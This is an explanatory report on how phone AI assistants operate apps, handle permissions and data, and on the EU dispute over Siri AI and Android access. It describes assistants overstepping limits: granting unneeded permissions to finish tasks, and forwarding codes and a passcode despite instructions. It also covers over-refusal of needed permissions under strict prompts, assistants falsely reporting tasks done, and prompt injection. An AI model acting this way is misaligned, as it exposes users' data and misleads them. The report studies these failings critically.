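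The two routes fail differently when the company redesigns its app. New colours and a new menu don't affect `get_quotes`. The function route breaks when the company removes a function, renames a required detail or changes what a function does. In the first two cases, the assistant normally gets an error that it can report. A change in what a function does is harder to notice. For example, if `book_ride` starts adding a tip by default, the call still succeeds and the assistant gets no error.

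Screen control works better after some redesigns than older automation did. A script that taps the same spot fails when a button moves, while a model that reads the screen can look for the button elsewhere. Changes to the steps themselves cause more trouble. Suppose a ride-hailing app used to have a "Choose" button followed by a "Confirm" button, but now books the car as soon as the user taps "Choose". The model could then order the ride while trying to select it, before the user has a chance to confirm.

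UA.News' *Apple opens Siri AI to third-party apps* describes Apple's own example, in which a user orders a car in a ride app, follows its progress in a Live Activity (a notice that updates on the lock screen) and then asks Siri AI to change the pickup address. The user doesn't have to name the app, because Siri can identify the ride from the Live Activity. Siri can also infer the app if it is open on the screen or has already been mentioned in the conversation. This is convenient, but Siri can pick the wrong app, for instance if the user has a taxi and a food delivery on the way at once.

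### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

A connector gives an assistant access to an outside service through the user's account there. Usually, the user signs in on the service's own page and approves a list of permissions, such as reading a calendar or adding events to it. The service then issues a token, a long string of characters that works like a key. The assistant's company stores the token and sends it with every request. The company never receives the user's password, but the token keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it.

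Each pairing of an assistant with a service used to need its own software, so five assistants and a hundred services could need 500 separate links. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that replaces these links with one common format, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. Each service now needs one MCP server and each assistant one MCP client, which can reduce the 500 links to 105 pieces of software.

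The assistant's client first requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the details it requires, and the assistant's software adds the tools to the model's list of operations. The client then passes the model's tool calls to the server and returns the results. The service needs to receive only the fields in the call, though a model can put more into those fields than the task requires. The result may also contain far more than the user asked about, such as a whole email thread when the question concerned one date.

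An MCP server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, much like the labels Kovalenko and Redchych put on the tools in their simulated office. Under the standard, clients should not rely on these labels unless they trust the server, because whoever runs the server writes them. The server can also change its list of tools after the user has connected it. An iPhone app's list of intents, by contrast, is part of the app, so changing it requires a new version.

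Connectors are the main route for assistants whose makers don't control a phone's operating system. Comparing Siri AI with such rivals, Viticci (2026) writes in *iOS and iPadOS 27* that no other company can match its access to the native apps people use every day. He also finds Siri AI's underlying models inferior to the competition, and good access doesn't help much when the model misunderstands a request.

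### Handing part of a job to another agent

A general assistant can also pass part of a job to a task-specific agent, which has its own model and instructions and usually fewer tools. For a business trip, the assistant might have one agent handle flights and another handle expenses. Having fewer tools can make each agent easier to control, since an expenses agent that can't send messages won't send one by mistake.

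A function such as `book_ride` needs an offer number and does one thing with it, whereas an agent receives a goal and decides how to reach it. A travel agent program, for example, might be told to "get her to Lisbon by Tuesday noon for under $400". The underspecification that Chan and colleagues describe therefore occurs twice, when the user instructs the assistant and when the assistant instructs the agent.

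Information can get lost in the handoff. Apple gives app developers a version of this arrangement called dynamic profiles, in which one conversation moves between, say, an accounting profile and a health profile. Apple's engineers described ways to remove earlier tool calls or summarise the conversation at the switch. This is useful because the on-device model can take in only 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, against about 32,000 for the server model. Removing old material also keeps the accounts out of the health profile. However, if a summary leaves out the $400 limit, the next model won't receive it.

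An assistant may also pass a task to an agent run by another company. Google introduced a protocol for this, Agent2Agent, in 2025. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills. It can accept a task, report progress and ask for more information without revealing its own instructions or tools, so the assistant can't see how it works. An airline's agent may also favour the airline's own flights over cheaper ones, which a user would expect from the airline's website but perhaps not from a personal assistant.

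What the agent can do depends on the access the assistant gives it. If the assistant passes on a token for the user's whole email account, an agent asked to find one booking can read everything else in the account. A token that covers only the booking and expires within the hour would be safer, if the service offers one. The user's approval is harder to pass on. If the user told the assistant to ask before paying, the assistant has to include that condition in the task or keep the payment step for itself.

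It isn't settled how much of this Siri AI will allow. In *App Intents*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked whether an app could give Siri AI one conversational entry point and have its own agent do the work, or had to declare each action separately. The developer also asked how Siri AI chains several intents together, how it handles an action that takes minutes, and whether apps must pass a review before taking part.

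### Coverage, reliability, limits and logs

| | App functions | Screen control | Connectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Actions that the developer has declared | Potentially any app with a screen, but in practice the apps the company supports | Services with an online account and a server for assistants |
| **Reliability** | Few steps, with a structured result or error | Many steps, each of which depends on reading the screen correctly | Few steps, but dependent on the network and an outside server |
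| **Limits** | Software can allow or block each function | Software can restrict the apps easily, but individual buttons only with difficulty | The token limits the account, and the tool list limits the actions |
| **Logs** | Function, details and result | Taps and typed text, which need screenshots to make sense | Calls and results, often stored by both companies |

Screen control could cover the most apps because it doesn't require companies, such as restaurant chains, to write any code. That is why Google uses it despite its drawbacks. Even so, Gemini works only with listed apps, and in some of them it can do little.

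Reliability depends heavily on the number of steps. Suppose each step succeeds 98% of the time and a single failure ruins the task. Two function calls would both succeed about 96% of the time, but twelve screen steps would all succeed only about 78% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and they understate the reliability of screen control in one respect, because a model can go back if it notices that it has opened the wrong page, though it doesn't always notice. Google warns that Gemini may tap the wrong button, add the wrong quantity to a cart or report that a task is finished when it isn't.

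The clearest advantage of app functions is that they are easier to limit. To let an assistant compare fares without booking, software can allow `get_quotes` and block `book_ride`. With screen control, both actions consist of taps, so something has to read the screen and recognise the booking button before the assistant presses it. Google says it designed Gemini to stay within the apps and actions relevant to the task, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Connectors fall in between, because some services offer a read-only token, while others only offer permission to read and change data together.

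A function call is also easier to check afterwards than a tap. If a log entry records `book_ride`, the offer number and the price, the user can see what happened. If it records a tap as a position on the screen, the user can learn almost nothing from it without the screenshot the model received. Storing the screenshots would solve this problem, but each one might contain an address, a private message or part of a card number.

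These advantages depend on how narrow the functions are. A developer could declare a single function, `handle_request`, that accepts any sentence and passes it to the app's own agent. The phone could then only allow or block the function as a whole, and the log would record what the assistant asked for but not what the app's agent did.

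## What the assistant is permitted to read and do

People use "permission" to mean three things. Technical access is what the assistant's software can reach. Consent is what the user has agreed to in general, usually by tapping a button in a dialog or settings menu, and it lasts until the user withdraws it. Authority for the present task is what the current request covers. For example, a user may have let the assistant manage files months ago and now ask it to "tidy my downloads folder", but that doesn't establish whether it may delete a tax return.

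An assistant may be able to open the photo library, and the user may have agreed to that during setup, but a request about downloads gives it no reason to look there. A user can also ask for help with a page that the assistant can't read. Android apps can mark a screen as secure, which blocks screenshots. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that this kept Doubao Mobile Assistant, a ByteDance product that operates apps through their screens, from seeing the protected pages.

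Phones use sandboxing to limit what each app can access, and they store the user's consent as permissions, which are listed in the settings and stay in force until changed. They generally keep no similar record of which apps, data and actions a particular request covers. That scope exists only in the user's sentence and the model's interpretation of it, so ordinary software has little to check a tool call against.

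### Least privilege

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires. The principle limits damage from any cause. An assistant without access to the photo library can't delete a wedding album, even if it mishears a word, makes a poor choice or is attacked.

A phone's downloads folder might contain bank statements, a scanned passport, a boarding pass and a takeaway menu. The phone could limit the assistant's access to these files in several ways.

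| Limit | What the assistant can reach | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Device** | Every app and file on the phone | It deletes photos that it takes for duplicates |
| **App** | Everything in the file manager, including other folders and cloud drives | It reorganises a folder that the user shares with colleagues |
| **Folder** | All files in Downloads | It opens the passport scan or deletes a statement the user needs |
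| **Task** | Names, types and dates of the files in Downloads, plus the right to create subfolders and move files into them | It puts the boarding pass where the user can't find it |
| **Time** | Whatever the other limits allow, but only until the job ends | Any of these mistakes, if it happens during the job |

The folder limit removes most of the risk and is easy to enforce, because software only has to compare a file's location with the permitted one. The task limit is narrower, but someone has to decide what tidying includes. Some users would expect the assistant to delete the extra menus, while others would be upset to lose anything. The least access a task needs depends on what the task is, so the underspecification that Chan and colleagues describe affects permissions as well as plans. A cautious design would let the assistant move files but require it to ask before deleting any.

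A time limit keeps an assistant's access from continuing long after the job is done. Without one, an assistant given access to a folder in December to tidy it could still read a medical report that the user downloads there in March.

Narrow access makes the assistant less useful. If it can see only the Downloads folder, it can't discover that the user has already saved a bank statement in another folder and no longer needs the copy in Downloads. Each limit can also give the user another question to answer or setting to understand, which gives companies a reason to ask once for broad access.

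### Why app permissions fit assistants badly

A confused deputy is a program with broad rights that someone tricks or leads into misusing them. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with an example from a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, could write to a protected directory because it stored usage statistics there. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the billing records. It had the right to change that file even though the customer didn't, and the system didn't check on whose behalf the compiler was writing.

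A phone assistant has broad permissions and uses them based on the text it reads. In one test, Zou and colleagues asked Doubao Mobile Assistant to forward a recently received message containing sensitive content, such as a verification code, and the assistant sent it to another contact. In that case, the assistant arguably only did as it was told. In another, it forwarded a seminar memo with a passcode in it, even though the memo explicitly said to leave the passcode out of any message.

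App permissions would not have prevented either leak. Each permission on Android and iOS is designed for one app and one kind of data, as when a weather app asks for the phone's location. It is reasonable to let a notes app read notes and a chat app send messages. But an assistant that uses both apps can carry text from one to the other, and neither permission covers that transfer.

Screen control weakens app permissions further, because the assistant can use the access of every app it operates. If a user denies Gemini the phone's location, Gemini will still see the pickup address when it opens a ride app. Zou and colleagues report that Doubao Mobile Assistant has system permissions to capture the screen and simulate touches, a combination they call "God Mode". An assistant with both permissions hardly needs another to read the user's contacts, because it can open the contacts app and read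 them there. Some of the limits they observed came from the product's own rules. Doubao refused to transfer money or delete email, and it did not work with some banking and messaging apps. Zou and colleagues consider excluding a whole app a crude remedy because it also blocks the app's harmless uses.

### Controls on current phones

Gemini's screen automation needs its own permission, which Google describes as allowing Gemini to read and interact with the content of other apps' screens. The user can choose "Always allow", "Ask every time" or "Do not allow". "Ask every time" ties consent more closely to the task, but the user still agrees to automation as a whole. For example, the user can't use this setting to let Gemini see the list of cars in a ride app but not the saved home address.

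Google's *Android's Agentic Future* promises a separate switch for each app later in 2026. A user could then give an assistant access to a grocery app but not a dating app, which would be much better than one switch for everything. Google also plans to list in Android's Privacy Dashboard which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. A user could see there that Gemini had opened the file manager, but not necessarily which files it had read.

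An assistant needs a special permission, `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS`, to run other apps' functions. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, Android grants it only to authorised system assistants, though any app can call its own functions. If a developer disables a function, no assistant can run it.

Users' control over this access is newer and less complete. According to Google's *AppFunctionManager* reference page for developers, Android automatically gives the calling assistant "always allow" access at installation unless the developer declares that an app supports "runtime user control". Without that declaration, the user has to find the system setting to restrict or block access. Google intends to ignore the declaration in a future release, presumably once all apps have to support the new control. Until then, assistants may have access that many users were never asked to approve.

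None of these settings limits the assistant to what a request requires. In one of Google's examples, an assistant calls a function that searches the user's email to find a noodle recipe from Lisa, then adds the ingredients to a shopping list. The function accepts any search term, so the assistant could also search for password-reset emails. `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS` would permit both searches.

### When an assistant meets a permission dialog

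Apps often ask for permissions during use, so an assistant that operates an app through its screen may encounter a dialog asking for access to the microphone or the user's contacts. If the assistant taps "Allow", it consents on the user's behalf, and the app may keep that access long after the task ends. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how models respond to such dialogs when no attacker is involved.

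The researchers took 67 tasks from AndroidLab, a set of tests for agents on Android. The tasks used five apps: Calendar, Clock, Contacts, Zoom and a music player called PiMusic. At the third step of each task, the researchers replaced the screen with an imitation of an Android permission dialog. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-VL and Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite. Each model received a screenshot with numbered buttons and a text version of the screen's contents, so unreadable text could not explain a bad decision. Every model faced each task with four different requests, for 1,072 trials in all.

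Only one of the four requests supported the task. When a user set an alarm, Clock asked in one version to send notifications, which it needs to alert the user. In the others it asked for the user's location to update time zones, the contacts to share alarms with friends, or the microphone so that the user could stop an alarm by voice. These features are convenient, but setting an alarm doesn't require them. The researchers held that an assistant should refuse such requests or leave them to the user, since the user had not authorised the trade-off. Three independent experts largely agreed with the classification. The one disputed case was whether looking up a contact requires access to the phone's calling function.

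All four models granted access that the task didn't need, but at very different rates. The researchers then repeated the test with extra instructions. One was a single sentence telling the model to check whether the task required the permission. The other told it to identify the task and the permission, judge whether the permission was strictly necessary, and deny it if not.

| Model | Needless requests granted | With one sentence | With four steps | Needed requests granted | With one sentence | With four steps |
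|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 56.1% | 18.2% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 52.9% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 26.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% | 74.2% | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 34.9% | 16.2% |

The models that granted the fewest unnecessary permissions also refused more of the requests they should have accepted. Without extra instructions, Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite let the Clock app send notifications in only 45.5% of the alarm tasks, so a user's alarm might never alert them. The one-sentence instruction worked well for Gemini and Qwen. The four-step instruction almost eliminated unnecessary permissions, but it would make an assistant irritating to use.

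Further experiments suggest that the models rely heavily on whether the app's name fits the task. In one, Calendar asked for access to the user's contacts "to let you share playlists", an unusual reason for a calendar app. The models allowed this in 6 of 41 trials when the user's task concerned music, but in 43 of 56 when it concerned the calendar. They allowed a more ordinary request from Calendar, for the user's location to suggest nearby venues, in 38 of 56 calendar tasks.

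The researchers also varied which app appeared to be asking and kept the rest of the dialog the same. During calendar tasks, the models granted 26 of 32 requests from Calendar and none of 32 from PiMusic. The researchers call this "App-Trust Bias", though it is partly sensible, since a music player that interrupts a calendar task should arouse suspicion. During music tasks, the models did not favor Calendar over PiMusic, so the bias isn't simply a preference for system apps.

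Gemini sometimes wrote in its visible reasoning that contacts seemed unrelated to the task, then concluded that it had to tap "Allow" to continue. The researchers treat such passages only as illustrations, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Still, a preference for finishing the task would explain much of the result, because a permission dialog covers the screen the model needs and "Allow" looks like the quickest way back to it.

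The test design limits what the results imply for actual products. The study used one agent framework, five apps and artificial dialogs, and some comparisons rest on only eight trials per model. The base instructions did not mention permissions. They offered functions for tapping, typing, swiping and ending the task, but none for asking the user a question, although leaving the decision to the user was one of the correct responses. A company can give its assistant a function for asking the user or stop it from touching permission dialogs at all. The study also has no human comparison group. In earlier research it cites, people granted excessive permissions out of habit, so a careless assistant may be no worse than its owner, but the assistant can accept many more dialogs without anyone noticing.

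*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* recommends separating the model that performs a task from whatever approves permissions, but acknowledges that the study did not test such a system. The closest test used a prompt that told a model to act only as a strict verifier of permissions. On a small set of calendar tasks, the four models given this prompt granted no needless requests but only 4 of 32 needed ones. When given a set of worked examples instead, Gemini granted all eight needed requests and none of the eight needless ones. Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite did the same with a four-step instruction, but with a similar instruction in the full set of tasks, it had granted only 14.3% of needed calendar requests. Eight tasks are too few to show that any of these prompts works.

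For now, it is safer for the phone to pass every new permission request to its owner. This would interrupt some tasks, but it shouldn't happen often, because an app normally asks for each permission only a few times. An unattended task would have to wait or go on without the permission.

### Where the data goes

Access limits determine what an assistant can read, but users may also care who else sees that information afterwards. When a request is too hard for the models on the iPhone, Siri AI sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers designed for private AI processing, according to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data*. Users can export a report of the requests their phone has sent there.

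Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises that only the user can access personal data sent to the servers it describes. According to Scientific American, Apple also says that the servers don't retain user data and that outside researchers can inspect them. Apple provides software that lets anyone install and test the system on a suitable Mac, and offers rewards of up to $1 million for finding flaws. These promises are stronger than an ordinary privacy policy because outsiders can check some of them.

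Willison quotes a post on Apple's security blog saying that Apple worked with Google and NVIDIA to extend Private Cloud Compute for the most demanding tasks, including agentic tool use. The models for these tasks run on NVIDIA hardware in Google's cloud. A complicated errand is therefore among the requests most likely to leave both the phone and the Apple-designed servers the system was first built on. Apple presents the extension as part of the same private system, so its promises still apply, but Apple now has to keep them on equipment it didn't make.

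The blog post *Apple's Siri AI or More Shouting into the Void about Private Agents* (2026) points out that what Apple calls "context" is "the raw data of your life", drawn from all of the user's apps. Private Cloud Compute can protect that data while a model processes it, but not after the assistant sends it to someone else. If Siri AI puts a private detail from an email into a message to the wrong person, that person can read it however secure the servers are.

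A test of the older Siri shows that a private server system protects only the requests that go through it. *AppleStorm* (Magid, 2025) found that when users dictated WhatsApp and iMessage texts, Siri sent the messages to Apple servers outside Private Cloud Compute, even when the task didn't require it. Siri also transmitted information about installed and active apps. Magid works for Lumia, which sells security products. His test also predates Siri AI by a year, so it can't show how the current assistant handles dictation, but it gives users a reason to ask which requests a company's privacy promise covers.

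Google has a similar system, Private AI Compute, which it lists among the protections for data used by proactive features such as Magic Cue. Google says many other Gemini Intelligence features rely on the same infrastructure as its existing products. For screen automation, human review is a more immediate concern. Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* describes a notice to users in a test version of the Google app from early 2026. According to the notice, if a setting called Keep Activity is on, trained reviewers look at screenshots from Gemini's work in apps, and Google uses the screenshots to improve its services. The notice also told users not to enter login or payment information into Gemini chats.

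The wording in a test version can change before release, and reviewers presumably see only a sample of the screenshots. Human reviewers can recognise mistakes that automatic checks miss, but human review also means that strangers may see private details the task didn't require, such as the saved home address in a ride app. Users can avoid this by turning off Keep Activity, but they may not realise from its name that the setting affects screenshots.

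Other people's data is harder to deal with because only the phone's owner consents. SlashGear gives the example of asking Siri AI for tickets to a film that a friend was talking about, which requires Siri to search what the friend wrote. The friend may use a different phone and may have turned off every AI feature on it, but has no setting that controls Siri's access to messages on someone else's device.

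A friend who messages the user expects them to read the message and perhaps repeat it, but doesn't expect a company to process it routinely. An assistant goes against that expectation when it goes through a whole conversation for every errand, sends parts of it to a server and exposes some of them to reviewers. Looking up one film title on the phone and keeping no copy is arguably closer to older practices, since people have always been able to show a letter to a third person and email companies have long stored both sides of a conversation.

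An assistant can often respect this expectation with little effort. It can search on the device, pass only the film's title to the cinema app, and discard the rest. For a request such as "summarise what my sister said about her illness", the assistant can't leave out the other person's private information. The best protection in that case is to keep the summary on the phone and not reuse it for later tasks.

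### Permissions derived from the request

Zou and colleagues propose an operating system, Aura, that would give an assistant permissions based on the user's current request. A system agent interprets the request and makes a plan, but can't operate other companies' apps itself. Each app has its own agent, which receives only the details it needs. A protected part of the operating system, the Agent Kernel, checks everything that passes between the agents.

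Every agent has a signed identity card listing every permission it may ever request, including the internet addresses it may contact. When the system agent plans a step, its language model derives the minimum permissions the step requires. The kernel rejects the step if any of those permissions is not on the card. For example, a calculator that requests the user's contacts fails this check. If the step passes but the agent doesn't yet have a permission it needs, the kernel prompts the user to grant it at that moment.

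Sensitive operations, such as making payments, reading contacts, installing apps and sending data over the internet, go through another check. Execution pauses while a second language model compares the operation with the user's original request and the steps so far. If the operation is consistent with them, as when "Call Mom" leads to a phone call, the model lets it proceed. Otherwise, it asks the user to confirm.

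From the request about the downloads folder, Aura's model might infer permission to list and move files in that folder only. Reading the photo library would then need new consent, even if the file manager's card allowed it. If the card listed no internet addresses, the file manager's agent couldn't upload the passport scan, even if the model badly misread the request.

Zou and colleagues compared Aura with two versions of Doubao Mobile Assistant on 80 tasks from the MobileSafetyBench benchmark. Aura completed 33 of the 35 low-risk tasks, compared with 26 and 27 for the Doubao versions. It carried out the harmful instruction in 2 of the 45 high-risk tasks, while the Doubao versions did so in 19 and 18. Aura took about 69 seconds per low-risk task, and Doubao took more than seven minutes.

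These results don't show that deriving permissions from the request caused the difference. Aura ran on a simulated phone, where its agents called imitation app functions, while Doubao had to operate apps through their screens. The two systems also used different models, and Aura had several other protections. Most of the high-risk tasks tested whether an assistant would help with something unethical, offensive or biased, or would mishandle private information. They didn't measure whether Aura gave its agents as little access as possible.

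The design would also be hard to introduce. App developers would have to build agents or structured functions for their apps, and phone makers would need secure hardware to protect the kernel. Developers would also have to register with a central authority that decides what each agent may request, which would give whoever runs it considerable power over the market. To reduce the delay caused by the checks, Zou and colleagues suggest an optional mode in which, after one operation of a certain type is approved, later ones go ahead while the check runs in the background. If that check finds a problem, the system withdraws the approval and alerts the user, but a message, for example, may already have been sent.

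Aura can also block operations it should allow. One of its two failures on low-risk tasks happened because the checking model misclassified a harmless operation as dangerous. In the other, the system agent repeated the same call until it ran out of time.

The larger difficulty is that Aura depends on a language model to judge what a task needs, and the models in the permission-dialog study did this inconsistently. Zou and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash in their agents, and a version of that model made the most needless grants in that study. Aura's model works in a different situation, since it lists permissions in advance and has no dialog blocking its way. But if it lists more permissions than the task needs, the kernel will allow the extra ones, up to the limit on the identity card, unless the user or the second model objects.

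Other designs also try to match permissions more closely to the task. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes giving an agent only the capabilities that the system generates from a declaration of its task. *AOHP* (2026) describes an operating system that tracks sensitive information as it passes through app screens, files and requests for approval. This tracking could catch a case like the seminar passcode, in which the assistant was allowed to read the memo and send a message, but not to put the memo's passcode in the message.

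Phone makers could adopt some of these protections without relying on a model to interpret the request. A file manager can enforce a folder limit, and a phone can end access after ten minutes or stop an agent from contacting unlisted addresses. These fixed limits would allow more than the ideal permission for each task, but the assistant couldn't get around them by arguing for an exception.

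## Which companies' assistants may have deep access to a phone

A user can grant an assistant a permission only if the maker of the phone's operating system offers that permission to the assistant's developer. Apple and Google reserve some of the deepest access, such as running other apps' functions, for system assistants.

In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for very large online platforms, restricts this control. Apple says it is withholding Siri AI from iPhones there because of the DMA. In July 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the law, used it to order Google to open Android to other companies' assistants.

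### What the law requires

The DMA applies only to companies the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and only for the platforms it names. According to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, Apple's platforms are the App Store, the Safari browser, iOS and iPadOS, while Google's include Android. A gatekeeper that breaks the rules can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20% for repeated violations.

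Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give other companies free access to the same operating system features that its own services use. In March 2025 the Commission explained what this meant for smartwatches, headphones and other devices that connect to an iPhone. An assistant needs much deeper access than a pair of headphones. If Siri AI can search the user's messages, read the screen and send a text, Apple must offer ChatGPT or Claude an equivalent way to do so once the user consents.

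The article makes an exception for "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" that protect the integrity of the operating system, if the gatekeeper can justify them. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that the Commission read this exception narrowly in the 2025 decision. The Commission held that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as further justifications, and that a gatekeeper can't restrict other companies merely because it doesn't trust them.

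### Why Apple withheld Siri AI

On 8 June 2026, the day it presented Siri AI, Apple announced that the assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with iOS 27. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames what it calls an "extreme interpretation" of the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Apple says that launching Siri AI in the EU would immediately oblige it to let any virtual assistant read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app, without the user continuing to see and control what the assistant does. It also cites security researchers who have shown that an attacker can hijack an AI system to steal personal data such as passwords and photos.

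Siri AI is available on Macs in the EU. The DMA designation doesn't cover macOS, so Apple can offer the assistant there without giving competitors the same access (Lefebvre, *Siri AI en Europe*, 2026).

Apple proposed an intermediary for the iPhone, called Trusted System Agent, that would let other assistants use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. The announcement includes little detail about how the agent would work, but Apple (2026) described what looks like the same idea a month earlier, in its response to a Commission consultation on Android. In that design, an outside assistant sends its request to an agent built into the operating system. The built-in agent carries out the operations the user has authorised and is supposed to block malicious or accidental harm.

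Suppose a user asks an outside assistant to text her flight number to her sister. With direct access, the assistant would search her mailbox, read the booking and call the messaging app's send function. With an intermediary, it could have Apple's agent find and send the number, and receive only confirmation that the message was sent. The assistant's maker would then never see the mailbox. Siri AI already limits what ordinary apps see in a similar way when it takes an address from an email and passes only the address to a chat app.

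### The Commission's reply and the talks since

The European Commission answers on its Q&A page that nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from launching new products in the EU, and that the decision was Apple's alone. It says Apple made no concrete proposal for complying with the law and only asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. The Commission considers such an exemption illegal and says it might have entrenched Apple's position in a new market. PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple’s Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that Apple was "simply unable" to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards.

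The two accounts of the 18 months may well describe the same plan. The gradual rollout Apple describes would have given Siri AI up to a year and a half with abilities that its competitors lacked, which is fairly called an exemption. Apple's claim that it designed an intermediary is harder to reconcile with the Commission's claim that it received no concrete proposal. Heute's *Apple-KI* reports that Apple did suggest an isolating layer and that regulators thought it didn't go far enough. Only the two parties know how complete the design was.

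Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the matter by video on 30 June. The headline of *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) called the talks "constructive", but the dispute was still unresolved in November. *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* reports that when Apple opened Siri AI to all app developers that month, it confirmed that EU iPhones, iPads and watches would remain excluded. Apple announced neither an agreement nor a launch date. The opening to developers doesn't affect the dispute, because it lets apps connect to Siri AI but gives other assistants no new access to iOS.

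Owners of EU iPhones therefore enter December 2026 without Siri AI. According to Heute, Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman estimates that it will arrive at the end of March 2027 at best. *Siri AI en Europe*, by Laurence, reports that Gurman also believes Apple is using the assistant's absence to put pressure on Brussels. Even if he is right about Apple's motives, the security objection could still be correct.

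### What the Commission decided about Android

The European Commission opened a parallel proceeding on Android on 27 January 2026, published draft measures on 27 April and adopted a final decision on 16 July. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the decision binds Google but carries no fine, and Google can challenge it in court. The decision covers 11 features, which the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts into four groups.

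| Group | What outside assistants gain | Where Google may require certification |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting the assistant** | The home button or navigation handle, and a spoken wake word | Neither |
| **Context** | Data that apps store on the phone, proactive suggestions, and live input from the microphone, camera and screen | Stored data and proactive suggestions |
| **Actions** | App functions, screen automation and system settings | All three |
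| **Computing resources** | Google's on-device models, the ability to run other models, and work in the background | None |

An outside assistant could then order a meal by operating a delivery app in a virtual window, as Gemini does. Android's system for this, Computer Control, has been reserved for Google's services. An outside assistant could also use app functions that the app's developer and the user have made available to assistants. Google has to include functions from several of its own apps, such as Gmail, Calendar and Messages. It can't make access depend on the user choosing the outside assistant as the default. Whenever it adds an ability to one of these features for its own services, it must give others that ability at the same time.

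None of this applies yet. Google has until 1 August 2027 to make the changes, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Gemini's own screen automation is not yet available in the EU either.

Users decide which assistants to install and which features each one may use. For the five features marked in the table's last column, Google may also require an assistant to meet privacy, security and integrity standards. Google and independent certifiers will check whether it does. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, and each application must receive an answer within four weeks.

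The July decision added this certification, according to Wolters Kluwer. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm. In May, Apple complained that the draft gave Google no apparent way to exclude a company it knew was breaking the law. The final decision addresses much of that complaint. It also departs from the 2025 decision on Apple's devices, in which the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper choose who benefits from access. According to Wolters Kluwer, the more likely explanation for this change is that the Commission sees assistants that act on a phone as riskier than watches and headphones.

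The Android decision doesn't bind Apple, but it is the best public guide to what the Commission might accept on an iPhone. It allows much less than the unlimited access Apple warned of in June.

### Whether outside assistants add a risk

Most of the arguments on this question are advocacy. Apple responded to the consultation as a company that wants to keep similar rules off the iPhone, and the Commission is defending its own decisions on its pages. Markeviciute (2026), in an EU Tech Loop commentary sceptical of the DMA, asks what measurable benefits the law has brought consumers and founders. The question is reasonable, but nobody can answer it for assistants until outside companies get their access.

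Apple bases its argument on the danger of deep access, which is real and applies to Siri AI too. Any assistant that reads email is exposed to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the text it reads, and any assistant can send a message to the wrong person. The security research that Apple cites is a reason to protect users from every assistant with such access, including Apple's own.

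The argument therefore needs a second premise, that outside assistants are more dangerous than the platform's own. This premise has some merit. An iPhone owner already has to trust Apple, which writes the software that stores and displays everything on the phone. Using another company's assistant means trusting that company too, with its own servers, employees and security mistakes. A criminal could also publish a fake assistant to collect people's messages. These risks add to those of the phone itself, even if most outside developers are as careful as Apple.

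Apple adds that the maker of an operating system has an incentive to protect users' security that app developers lack. This argument is much less convincing, because OpenAI and Anthropic would also lose customers if their assistants leaked private messages, and Apple and Google have a commercial interest in keeping competitors out.

A phone maker's model isn't necessarily more careful than another company's, either. In the permission-dialog experiment, Google's Gemini 3 Flash granted needless requests far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5. That result can't be used to rank the commercial assistants, but it gives no reason to assume that the platform's own assistant is safer.

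The Mac complicates Apple's argument, because macOS lets users give other companies' apps permission to read most of the disk or control other apps, and Apple still offers Siri AI on EU Macs. Apple could reply that people expect stricter protection on a phone, which often holds their banking apps and receives their login codes. Its submission describes sandboxing and hardware encryption as "structural commitments" of the iPhone. Apple can therefore tolerate broad access by other companies on a personal device, but the same access might not be as safe on a phone.

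### What certification, an intermediary and consent can do

Consent is the weakest of these protections. Apple argues that people can't understand lasting, system-wide permissions that interact across several apps, and research on ordinary app permissions supports this, since people often grant too much out of habit. Consent screens let users choose who gets access, but they don't limit what the assistant does with it. These objections apply equally to any company's assistant, including both ChatGPT and Gemini.

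Certification can keep out fake assistants and companies with poor security, but it is less suited to judging how a language model will behave. One criterion in the Android decision is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and Wolters Kluwer points out that this isn't a metric anyone can test. A developer can also change the model on its servers after the assistant has passed, in which case the certificate describes an older version. The power to suspend an assistant helps because some faults appear only in use.

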